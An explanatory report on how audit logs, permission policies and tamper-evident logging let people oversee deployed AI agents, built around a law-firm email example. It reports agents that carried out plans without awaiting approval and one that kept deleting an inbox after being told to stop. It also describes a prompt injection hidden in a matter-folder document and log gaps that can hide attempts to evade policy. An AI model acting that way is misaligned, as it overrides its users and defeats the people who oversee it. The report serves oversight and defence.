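# Audit logs and permission policies for deployed AI agents: what they prove and what they cannot show

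## Agents, logs and permission policies: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers in text, an agent can also send email, query a database, make a payment or run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the developer of the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

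Companies that deploy agents make claims about how they control them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) collects typical ones, for instance that the system logs every action or that a person approves every external email. These claims appear in system documentation, procurement answers and incident reports, and other people later have to decide whether to believe them.

A tool call is one request by the model to perform an action. An action log is a stored record of an agent's tool calls, their results and the decisions made about them, and it provides evidence after the agent has acted. A permission policy is a set of machine-checkable rules, applied before the agent acts, that determine which tool calls it may make, with which arguments and under which conditions.

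Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events (logs). According to Zhao, the duty applies from December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

### One email, from request to delivery

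A law-firm version of Zhao's small teaching case, which uses invented records, illustrates the terms. A law firm runs a document agent that is permitted to read one matter folder (the firm's file on one client's case), summarise its contents and email documents. A lawyer asks it to send the summary to the outside counsel on the case.

According to Anthropic's technical documentation page *How tool use works*, a model never runs an operation on its own. It emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result is returned to the conversation. In the law firm's case, the request, or tool call, consists of the tool's name, `send_email`, and the arguments it needs, which are the recipient's address, the text of the message and the attachment. At this stage the email exists only as model output and has not left the firm.

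The harness receives those lines. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines a harness as "the software scaffolding around a model". It runs the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. This is the first point where a rule can stop the email. Before the harness carries out the call, it can check it against the permission policy, which might allow `send_email` only to the outside counsel's domain and only after a lawyer has approved the attachment. The harness then runs the call, refuses it or holds it until a person decides. Anthropic's applications offer users much the same choice for each action: always allow, needs approval, or block. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, also places permission policies between the model proposing an action and that action taking effect.

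If the call passes, the harness connects to the firm's mail server and sends the message. The firm can also set a rule on the mail server to refuse every message from the agent's account to an unlisted domain. This rule still applies if the harness has a bug or somebody has loosened its settings. Security engineers call a component an enforcement point if every action must pass through it and it can stop the action. A harness or a mail server is an enforcement point only if the agent has no way around it.

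Once the mail server accepts the message, the harness reports the result to the model and writes a log entry. In Zhao's illustration, an entry holds the time, the agent's version, the user it acted for, the tool, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and an identifier for matching the entry to other systems' records. Zhao's firm also has an authorization server, which issues each permission as a grant (a recorded permission that covers stated actions for a stated time) and logs it. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs each delivery. One email can therefore leave traces in three logs, each supplied by a different team. All three teams work for the same firm, which matters to a client who distrusts the firm as well as its agent.

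*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, the ready-made software from which companies build agents. It found that only the harness wrote the record in all sixteen, so the program that acts also writes the account of what it did. This finding applies to the frameworks as released. A firm that routes its mail through a gateway has a second record, even if nobody compares the two.

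Who can keep a first-hand record of a tool's actions also depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. The law firm's software sends the email, so it can log the sending directly. If the agent searches the web for a precedent, Anthropic's machines run the search and the firm can record only the results it receives.

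### The parties, and one ambiguous word

The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and controls its logs and settings. The vendor is the company that sells the agent, or the platform it runs on, and makes claims about its oversight. If the law firm installed the document agent on its own systems, the firm is the operator. If the vendor hosts the agent as an online service, the vendor is also the operator, and the firm depends on it for the agent's logs.

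An outside party is anyone who must judge the claims without controlling the system. Examples include a customer of a hosted service, a regulator, a researcher, a journalist, and the client whose confidential document was emailed to the wrong person. A customer can negotiate for access to logs before signing a contract, while the client may learn that an agent was involved only after the email has been sent.

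Writers on AI mostly use "capability" to mean what a model can do. Here the word has its computer security meaning, a token that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. An agent holding only a capability to read the matter folder could read that folder's contents but could not open the folder next to it, however skilled the model was.

### Four questions in one sentence

Suppose the vendor of the document agent advertises "a tamper-proof log of every action, with policy-enforced approvals". The phrase sounds like one assurance. It answers, or appears to answer, four separate questions:

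- Was the action recorded? This concerns a single event: whether the log has an entry for the email to the outside counsel, with enough detail to identify it.
- Is the record unchanged? This is integrity, the property that the entries are the same as when the harness wrote them. Vendors usually support it with a hash chain, a technique that makes later edits detectable.
- Are all actions in it? This is completeness, the property that every relevant action has an entry.
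- Was the rule enforced? This concerns the policy: whether some component would have stopped an email without the approval that the policy demands.

Whether an action was logged, whether the log is unaltered, whether it is complete, and whether the agent's permission rules held are largely separate questions. Suppose the harness logs an email that the agent sent on Monday, and an administrator changes the recipient's address in the entry on Tuesday. The log still has an entry for the email but has lost its integrity. If nobody changes that entry but a different email was never logged, every entry is unaltered but the log is incomplete. Even a complete and unaltered log may show that a rule was broken, for example by recording that a client's document went to a newspaper without the required approval.

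A rule can also be enforced without a log. A mail server might block every unapproved message and keep no record of doing so, although the firm would then struggle to prove that the rule was enforced.

Financial auditors drew part of this distinction long before agents existed. Zhao cites ISA 315, an international auditing standard that separates occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) from completeness (whether every event was recorded). Integrity is the easiest of the four to demonstrate by technical means, but it is also easy to read too much into. Dai and colleagues use "seal" to mean a hash chain or signature that a harness computes over its own record. They say a seal proves only that nobody has changed the record since the harness wrote it, so an entry that was false when written can still have a valid seal.

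Enforcement is the hardest to establish from a log. If the March log shows no email to an unlisted address, the policy may have blocked several attempts, or the model may never have tried and the block may not work at all. The agent's settings do not resolve this either, since a screenshot of an approval setting is evidence only of how it was set. Zhao writes that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did.

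### Recording, limiting and instructing

Operators can also influence an agent through alignment training and prompts, which people often mix with logs and policies when they discuss oversight. Alignment training is the part of a model's training that shapes how it tends to behave. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause and ask. The prompt is the text that the model reads before and during its work, where an operator can write "never email a document without approval".

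Both affect which tool calls the model is likely to request, but neither checks or records a call once the model has made it. Liu similarly says that training shapes a model's general tendencies, while the harness sets the conditions under which the model may act. A well-trained model can still carry out a harmful tool call if the harness is permissive, and even a strict harness cannot turn a poor summary of the matter folder into a good one.

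An agent can receive an instruction, and even acknowledge it, without following it. Liu reports that agents told to produce a plan and wait for approval have sometimes produced the plan and then carried it out without waiting. In another case, an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, kept deleting a security researcher's inbox despite explicit instructions to stop. Liu draws these cases from practitioners' experience and gives no failure rate, so they do not show how common such behaviour is.

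Attackers exploit the same weakness on purpose. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will process. The law firm's matter folder probably contains documents from the opposing side, and one of them could include a line telling the agent to forward the summary to another address. Training makes a model more likely to recognise the trick, but Anthropic states that even its combined defences are no guarantee. If the policy permits email only to the outside counsel's domain, and the agent has no other way to send data out, the summary will not reach that address even if the attack goes undetected. The log might show afterwards that the model requested the forwarding.

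An outside party often cannot tell from a vendor's wording which of these mechanisms is in place. For example, Anthropic describes a harness in plain language as the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, and gives the example of a harness that might tell the model never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. An operator could write that rule as a sentence in the prompt, which the model will probably follow, or as code that holds every submission until a user clicks a button. The two would look the same in marketing material and in most day-to-day use.

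The same component can both limit and log what an agent does. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that intercepts an outgoing email, tests it against a data-handling policy, asks for a person's approval where the operator requires one, and writes a signed record whether or not it blocks the message. This is good engineering because the record is made where the decision happens. Nian and colleagues still distinguish blocking, which prevents harm at the time, from recording, which lets somebody determine later whether the system complied.

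### What an independent audit is, and why many readers have none

In an independent audit, someone with no stake in the answer examines the evidence and reports a conclusion to others. Professionals usually audit claims outside financial accounts through an assurance engagement under the international standard ISAE 3000. Zhao explains that before accepting the work, the practitioner checks whether there are suitable criteria for judging the claim and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. "Our agent is safe" fails this test because it lacks such criteria. "Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of the email policy" could pass, if the firm can produce the records. A full engagement also covers how large an error must be to matter, how many items to sample and whether the auditor is independent. Zhao adapts the structure of such an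 engagement to agents but leaves those three matters aside.

Nian and colleagues distinguish auditability from auditing. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence, while auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened and checking it against policy. A vendor that calls its agent "fully auditable" is claiming that the agent has the property, not that anyone has audited it.

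Often nobody independent has audited the logs, or the result is not available to the person who needs it. The operator controls the logs and decides who may see them, so an audit generally needs the operator's cooperation or legal power to compel it, and a journalist or an injured client has neither. Nian and colleagues cite earlier research on structural barriers that can deny auditors the access and resources they need for a meaningful evaluation. Anthropic described a similar gap in agent testing in April 2026, writing that companies test how well their agents resist prompt injection and how reliably they flag uncertainty, but that each company uses its own methods and nobody independently verifies the results. That statement covers tests of behaviour, not logs or permission policies, but it comes from a vendor with little reason to overstate the problem.

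## What an agent's log records, and who writes it

Several programs handle the law firm's email on its way out, and any of them can record it, but none handles the whole event. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that the model that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. What a record can show therefore depends on which program keeps it.

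### Six places to keep a record

The harness can write the most detailed log entry because it handles the user's request, the model's output, the arguments of each tool call, the outcome of any permission check and the tool's result. It has no information about what happens beyond the tools it calls. If the agent is allowed to run commands on a computer, one command can start a script that sends forty emails, and the harness will log the command but not the emails. The operator controls the harness, so the team responsible for the agent's behaviour usually also controls the main record of it.

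A tool gateway is a separate program that passes calls between the harness and the tools. It can log each call's name, arguments and response, including the calls it refuses. It usually receives none of the conversation, so its entries do not show why the agent made a call. It also does not log calls that bypass it. The law firm's mail gateway is a tool gateway for email only, and it belongs to the IT department, which may have no stake in how the agent performs.

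In many firms, an identity team runs the authorization server, which records who requested a permission, who approved it, what it covers and when it expires. The server does not record what the agent then does. An access token, the credential that carries the permission, can typically be used for several transactions and is broader than any one of them needs, according to a draft on agent authorization from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which develops the internet's technical standards. One entry in the server's log may therefore cover a single email or a hundred.

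If the firm rents its model over the internet, the model provider's machines receive the prompt, the tool descriptions and earlier results, and return the tool call. The provider can log a call to send an email to a particular address, but it can tell whether the harness sent, changed or blocked that email only from the result the harness returns in the next step. The firm cannot edit the provider's log, so it appeals to a client who distrusts the firm, but the provider decides how long to keep it and who can see it. If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there is no such outside record.

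The target system is the one on which the action takes effect, such as a database, a bank or the recipient's mail server. It records the deleted row, the booked payment or the accepted message. It has no entries for attempts that never reached it, and it often records only the account that acted. If a lawyer and the agent share an account, the entry does not distinguish between them. Who controls the target system depends on the action. The firm runs its own database, for example, but not the outside counsel's mail server.

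Network equipment logs which machine opened each connection, the destination, the time and the volume of data. Encryption normally hides the contents, so a network log might show that the agent's machine sent three megabytes to a file-sharing site at 10:02, but not which document it sent. Network logs are useful because they also include connections that the harness never logged, as long as the traffic crosses equipment that the network team or the cloud company monitors.

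An audit-architecture draft submitted to the IETF starts from this division and proposes that every participant write its own record and pass a shared context with each request, so that somebody can join the records later.

### One entry, field by field

Zhao gives a sample entry from an agent's log for an email much like the law firm's.

| Field | Sample value | What a reader can learn from it |
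|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | Which entries in other logs concern the same email |
| Agent and version | doc-agent/2.4.1 | Which software acted |
| Subject | user:alvarez | On whose behalf it acted |
| Tool | send_email | What kind of action it was |
| Recipient | the outside counsel's address | Where the document went |
| Attachment hash | 9f2c…e1 | Exactly which file went out |
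| Grant and issuer | g-5531, as.example-firm.com | Which permission the agent relied on, and which server can confirm it |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | Whether the approval came before the sending |

The hash is a short code that software computes from the attachment's contents, and it changes if the file changes. The grant field contains only the agent's own statement that a permission existed. In Zhao's example, the authorization server's log confirms that statement with an approval at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and hash. The mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15.

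Even this entry does not show whether the email was sent or which version of the email policy applied. Aegis, the tool-call firewall that Nian and colleagues use as their working example, also stores the tool's output and the policy decision.

Without the arguments (the recipient and the attachment hash), the entry shows only that version 2.4.1 of the agent, acting for Alvarez, called the email tool at 10:02:14 and cited grant g-5531. The firm can still count its agent's emails, see which users the agent served and find out which version was running. But it can no longer tell from this log what was attached or who received the message, whether the outside counsel or a newspaper. It therefore cannot check whether the address was on the approved list or whether the grant covered this email.

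The grant log or the gateway's log may still hold the missing details. An investigator needs the correlation identifier to match entries between logs. Without it, they have to match entries by time, which fails once the agent sends several messages in the same second.

### Five dimensions of an auditable record

Nian and colleagues divide an audit verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether the action complied with a rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the record, which they call a dimension and assess with two measures.

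| Dimension | The auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action coverage rate*: the share of relevant actions with any entry. *Record fidelity*: for actions with an entry, the average share of the necessary fields that survive |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Lifecycle phase coverage*: the share of a run's phases that the record identifies. *Gap burden*: the total length of the missing phases, in time or steps |
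| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | *Structural policy decidability rate*: the share of rules that the record can decide. *Audit detection latency*: the time from a violation until the record allows somebody to establish it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Attribution completeness*: the share of relevant actions with a full chain back to whoever started the task. *Attribution chain depth*: the average number of links in the recovered chain |
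| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | *Integrity strength*: four grades, from no protection to digital signatures. *Verification cost*: the time it takes to check the whole record |

The relevant actions include tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents. Two measures in the same row can differ widely. Suppose the document agent takes ten relevant actions and the log has an entry for each, but every entry holds only two of the five fields that a reader needs to reconstruct the action. Action coverage is 10/10, or 1.0, while record fidelity is 2/5, or 0.4. A vendor could truthfully say that it logs every action, even though each entry lacks three of the necessary fields. Similarly, Nian and colleagues note that a phase coverage of 0.9 may mean one missing step or a thousand, so they add the gap burden.

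A run is auditable under the paper's definition if seven of the ten measures meet thresholds set for the deployment. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe the quality of an audit but do not determine whether one is possible. The paper gives no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so a vendor that calls a run auditable in this sense should publish the ones it uses.

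The coverage rate is also hard to measure because its denominator is the number of relevant actions that took place, which can't be determined from the log under examination. Counting them requires a controlled test or a record from another source. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five dimensions on a single deployed system.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

When assessing policy checkability, Nian and colleagues consider only structural rules, which a program can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer falls outside their framework because checking it requires a judgement about meaning. Checking a record against a structural rule can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell.

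Their central proposition concerns that third result. *F* is the set of fields that a rule requires, and *R* is the set of fields found in at least one of the entries that could help to decide the rule, including entries for approvals. A verdict requires *F* ⊆ *R*, so the rule is undecidable if even one required field is missing from all of these entries.

By the paper's own account, this is not a deep result and follows almost directly from the definition of a decidable rule, but its practical consequence is large. Developers choose a log's fields once, when they design its format. If they leave out the recipient, every rule about recipients is undecidable for every email the agent sends, even if the log records ten times as many events. A later investigation cannot recover the missing information if it left no trace elsewhere.

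This definition of decidability is stricter than an auditor needs. Suppose a rule requires both an approved address and an approved attachment, and the log records addresses but not whether attachments were approved. An entry showing a message to a newspaper at an unapproved address proves a violation, whether or not the attachment was approved. Under the paper's definition, the rule would still be undecidable. In practice, an auditor missing a required field can never confirm compliance, but can still find a violation if the other fields reveal one.

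### Why retries, blocked attempts and handovers go missing

Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose log shows a query of customer records followed by an email. Before that email went out, the agent had tried to send a different one, a policy check had blocked it, the agent had changed the text, and a person had approved the second attempt. Because the log omits these steps, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get around the policy.

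Such steps go missing for ordinary engineering reasons. Developers often design logs to track successful work, with one entry for each completed call, so blocked calls are left out. The target system has no record of a blocked call either, because the call never reached it. Retries can also go unrecorded when a software library resends a failed request automatically and reports only the final result to the harness. Aegis avoids part of this problem by storing "allowed", "blocked", "pending" and "approved" as separate states.

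Phase coverage, as Nian and colleagues define it, does not distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that the software may need to mark the start and end of each phase in the log, but they leave the problem open. If the law firm's log contained such markers for every policy check, it would at least show that the checks ran during a month with no blocked emails.

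Speed is a weak reason to leave these events out. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check and record each one, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Aegis's own developers reported this figure, but even ten times the delay would be hard for a user to notice.

Delegation is harder to record because no single program takes part in every step. Suppose the document agent hands a research task to a second agent, which picks an outside supplier's add-on, and the add-on calls a commercial database. The second agent's log may show the database call but not who started the task or how the agent chose the add-on. Surapani and colleagues add that delegation between agents can branch and merge, so a log with only one "called by" field cannot represent it. Aegis records the program that made the call and the session it belonged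 to, but it also misses the full chain of delegation that led to the call.

Handovers between companies make an agent's output harder to attribute, because each company holds only part of the trace and people copy the output into reports or ticketing systems that discard the accompanying data. Nian and colleagues tested whether the text alone could reveal its origin. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the key registry can estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, it attributed between 82 and 87 percent of the text units correctly. In a harsher test that stripped every agent identifier, agent-level attribution fell to between 21 and 24 percent, compared with at most about 4 percent for the other methods tested. The method can help show which agent wrote a passage, but not whether that agent had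 permission to send it.

### What privacy costs the record

The sample entry records an employee's name, the person she wrote to, the time and the file. Thousands of such entries would reveal a law firm's clients and much of its activity to its administrators and to anyone who stole the log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data minimisation, the EU data protection principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. They list possible remedies, including redaction and hashing, but have not established which of them leave a record good enough for an audit, which depends on the rule being checked.

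The IETF draft recommends that services log an identifier or a hash of an access token instead of the token itself, because an attacker who finds a working token in a log file can use it. The auditor loses little, because the identifier is enough to find the matching grant.

Redacting the recipient from a log has the same effect as never recording it, because an auditor can no longer check whether the agent followed rules about recipients. If the firm instead replaces each address with a fixed code, the auditor can still see, for example, that forty messages went to the same address. If the firm keeps the list matching codes to addresses under separate control, it can reveal a single address when a dispute requires it.

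Hashing works well for attachments. A client who holds the disputed document can compute its hash and look for a match in the log, which doesn't reveal the contents to anyone else. The match has to be exact, so a copy saved in another format will not be found. Email addresses are a poor fit because people can guess them. Anyone with the log and the firm's contact list can hash every contact and compare the results. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret, prevents this, but the auditor then has to get the key from the operator. Hashing the whole address also hides the domain, so if the policy allows only the outside counsel's domain, the firm would have to store the domain separately in readable form.

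Sampling means keeping entries for only some actions, which saves storage and limits exposure. A sampled log can be used to estimate how often something happens, but it can't support a claim about every action. If the harness keeps a random tenth of its email entries and the agent sends one forbidden email, there is a 90 percent chance that the log has no entry for it. If the agent sends five, the chance that none of them is logged is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. An auditor who draws a sample from a full log can still check the other entries if the sample turns up a problem.

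Retention periods matter most to people who learn of an incident late. An investigation that needs several records must happen before the first of them is deleted. If the agent's log is kept for a year but the mail gateway deletes its entries after ninety days, nobody can compare the two four months after the incident.

For records kept outside the agent's control, Zhao advises storing only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting access and retention. This is a sensible way to choose fields, provided the firm writes its rules first. It helps less when an incident raises a question nobody anticipated, which will probably happen sometimes with agents that have broad access.

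### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU AI Act contains the most direct legal duties to keep logs, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* lists uses that would make an agent high-risk, such as scoring credit applications, filtering résumés and triaging emergency calls. The law firm's document agent does none of these. The Act also makes an exception for systems that do not materially influence decisions, though an agent that acts on its own results would be unlikely to qualify.

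Article 12 requires automatic logging throughout the system's lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring both after the product reaches the market and by the organisation using the system. The article doesn't prescribe a format or particular fields. Article 13 requires the documentation to explain how the organisation using the system can collect and interpret the logs. Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept for at least six months, and other sector rules may require longer.

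As of October 2026, the Article 12 duty does not yet apply to any operator. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. Help Net Security's summary predates this final change and still gives August 2026.

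An operator could satisfy the wording of Article 12 with a log that only the harness writes, because the article does not specify who writes the log, require a second, independent record, or mention tamper-proofing. One writer, who is developing a product that signs agent logs, argues in Help Net Security that logs have no value as evidence if someone can alter them undetected, which overstates a fair point.

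Two technical standards are meant to fill in some of the detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes them as serving Article 12 together. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. Its project record shows it at the final-draft stage from 28 August 2026, and ISO lists it as "under publication", with final production steps that can take up to seven weeks. The European bodies are working to adopt the text themselves, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* entry gives a publication date of 14 June 2027.

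The other standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is at an earlier stage. It is a European standard for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into use. Its catalogue entry shows that it entered the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on a draft, on 28 May 2026, and lists publication for 30 May 2027. Zhao found it marked "under approval" at the end of September. If it is published on schedule, companies will have about six months before the first legal deadline.

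The IETF's work is more specific about fields. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, drafted rules for how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions. Their affiliations include AWS, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, which continues under the name *draft-ietf-wimse-aims* and which Zhao calls AIMS, for AI Identity Management System. It remains a work in progress and creates no legal duty. The July text requires every audit event to record at least:

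- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

For the law firm's email, this minimum would produce nearly the same entry as the one that lost its arguments. It would show that the agent asked to send an email for Alvarez and that the server allowed it. As Zhao points out, the list does not require the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient, although OWASP, a software security foundation, asks operators to log them in separate security guidance. The list also has no field for the action's result, so an operator could meet the minimum without recording whether the email was sent. The draft requires tamper-evident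 records but leaves the retention period to each deployment's security policy.

Another proposal before the IETF would narrow the gap by linking each authorized request to a hash of the request the software recorded as sent. Anyone with the original request could then check that it matches what the server allowed. The hash alone would still not reveal the recipient.

Kasselman and colleagues deliberately leave the format of the permission policy and the criteria for compliance to each deployment. They require only that the policy be versioned, reviewable and consistently applied. An operator can therefore record every field on the list and still have no written rule to check the entries against.

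## How a log is made tamper-evident

An agent's log normally sits on machines that the operator controls, so an administrator can change an entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses this problem for computer logs in general. Crosby and Wallach considered it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from altering or destroying records it holds, so they aimed to make logs tamper-evident, meaning that tampering can be detected. Techniques for doing this are much older than AI agents, and products that advertise "immutable" agent logs mostly reuse them.

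### Hashes and chains

A cryptographic hash function, like the one used for the attachment hash in the sample log entry, turns any input into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, produces 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 code, a property called collision resistance. Anyone who keeps the 32 bytes can therefore check later whether the input has changed.

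A separate hash for each entry would not reveal that somebody had deleted an entry or changed the order. Log designers therefore link the hashes in a chain:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry i)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two pieces end to end. Each hash depends on its own entry and the previous hash, and therefore on every earlier entry. The first entry has no previous hash, so the software uses a fixed starting value instead. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against digitally signed mandates, builds its log with essentially this formula.

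Suppose the law firm's agent has written five log entries, and the third records that it emailed a client's summary to a newspaper. An administrator wants to hide the email. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original hash | Recomputed after an edit to entry 3 | Recomputed after deletion of entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the matter folder | a41c | a41c | a41c |
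| 2. Wrote the summary | 7be0 | 7be0 | 7be0 |
| 3. Emailed the newspaper | 52d9 | 9d37 | (gone) |
| 4. Emailed the outside counsel | e80f | 04ba | 6c28 |
| 5. Closed the task | 13c6 | f15e | b7d3 |

The administrator first replaces the newspaper's address in entry 3 and leaves the stored hashes alone. A checker who recomputes the chain from the beginning matches the stored hashes for entries 1 and 2, but gets 9d37 for entry 3, where the log has 52d9. Entries 4 and 5 also fail because the changed hash feeds into theirs. If the administrator overwrites the third hash with 9d37, entry 3 passes, but entry 4 still fails because the harness computed its stored hash, e80f, from 52d9.

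The administrator then deletes entry 3 and recomputes the two hashes after it, replacing e80f with 6c28 and 13c6 with b7d3. The log now has four entries, each hash follows from the one before, and every check passes. The checks would also pass if the administrator recomputed the chain after the edit. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can do this. It takes very little time for a log of ordinary size.

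Removing the newest entries is even easier. If the administrator deletes only entry 5, the other four keep their original hashes, so nothing needs recomputing. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a test of this on a chained and signed agent log. The checks detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

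Descriptions of hash chains often omit that whoever holds the log can edit entries and recompute the chain. Brian Kuan's open-source package halo-record uses a hash chain for an agent's log. On its PyPI page, *halo-record*, Kuan calls the result "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit" and writes that a chain the vendor holds itself proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries. He also warns there that an operator can delete a bad day's entries and recompute the chain. When Kuan announced the package on Hacker News, in *Show HN*, a reader asked why the holder couldn't edit entries and recompute the chain too. Kuan agreed that the protection depends on publishing hashes outside the operator's control.

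### Signatures and who holds the key

A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from a piece of data using a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code but cannot use that key to produce a new one. If the harness signs every entry, an intruder who can change the file but doesn't have the private key cannot rewrite the log and have it pass the check.

The administrator in the example may well have the key. A harness that signs entries as it writes them needs access to the key, so someone who controls the harness's machine can usually use the key too. The firm can reduce this risk by having another department sign, or by keeping the key in a separate device that logs its use. These steps protect the firm from one dishonest administrator, but a client is still unprotected if the firm itself is dishonest. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual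 proposal to the IETF for a standard agent log, makes the hash chain part of the format but leaves signatures optional.

A signature is still useful as evidence against the party that made it. If the firm gives a client a signed log in March and a regulator a different signed version of the same entries in June, the two documents together prove that the firm changed its account, provided someone kept the first version.

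Forward security deals with an attacker who breaks in and steals the key. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed it for audit logs in 1997 under the name "forward integrity". In a simple version, the logging machine and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same secret key. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to compute a code, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old key. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who takes over the machine at entry 400 finds the current key but cannot forge codes for the first 399 entries. The trusted computer can derive every key from the first one and check every code.

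*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries. In both versions, the person who checks the log needs secret keys that could also be used to forge it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that an outside party can check a log without being able to forge one.

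All these schemes depend on the logging machine working correctly until the break-in. An operator that plans to rewrite its own log can keep a copy of the first key. Forward security therefore helps a firm show which part of its log survived an attack, but it does little for a client who suspects the firm itself.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

That client needs only a small piece of the log, kept where the firm cannot rewrite it. This piece, called a checkpoint, consists of the number of entries and the latest hash, which in the example would be 5 and 13c6. A witness, a party outside the operator's control, stores the checkpoint.

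If the administrator now deletes entry 3 and recomputes the chain, or just deletes entry 5, the log has four entries instead of the five recorded in the checkpoint. If the administrator edits entry 3 and recomputes the chain, the count still matches, but the last hash is f15e instead of 13c6. To get past the checkpoint, the administrator would have to find a different sequence of five entries whose chain ends in the same hash, which collision resistance rules out in practice.

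The witness learns almost nothing about the firm's business. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), another individual IETF proposal, states that a checkpoint reveals only the log's size and how often the operator publishes. However, the witness cannot supply a missing entry or confirm what an entry contained. A reader must get the entries from the firm or someone else who has them and compare them with the checkpoint.

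Mih treats a witness run by the log's producer as just a replica. If the firm's IT department stores the checkpoints, this gives the firm's management some protection against the agent team, but gives the client none against the firm. Mih therefore requires any producer that claims its log is witnessed to name the witnesses.

A first checkpoint offers no protection for the period before it, because a witness seeing a log for the first time has no earlier state to compare it with. On the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a project that develops publicly checkable logs, a participant said that a pair of witness signatures shows that every entry covered by the earlier one is still present in the later log. If the law firm starts using a witness on 1 March, February's entries are fixed from then on as they stood that day, but the firm could have rewritten them on 28 February.

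Mih and Kuan both say that a witness adds "completeness", meaning that nobody has removed entries from the part of the log that a checkpoint covers. A witness cannot detect an action that the harness never logged, so its checkpoints do not establish completeness in the sense used here.

### Merkle trees: checking one entry without the whole log

Checking a hash chain takes a lot of data. To confirm that one email is in the log, a client would need the rest of the log, including entries about other clients. A witness would need everything added since yesterday's checkpoint to confirm that today's extends it. Crosby and Wallach estimated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event belongs to a log of 80 million. Their prototype proved this with 3 kilobytes by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree.

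The software hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates with which websites prove their identity, uses Merkle trees to let anyone check those logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, illustrates the structure with a log of seven entries. In the diagram, the letters are hashes and the numbers are entries.

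```
                root
            /          \
          k              l
        /   \          /   \
      g       h      i       j
     / \     / \    / \      |
    a   b   c   d  e   f     |
    |   |   |   |  |   |     |
    1   2   3   4  5   6     7
```

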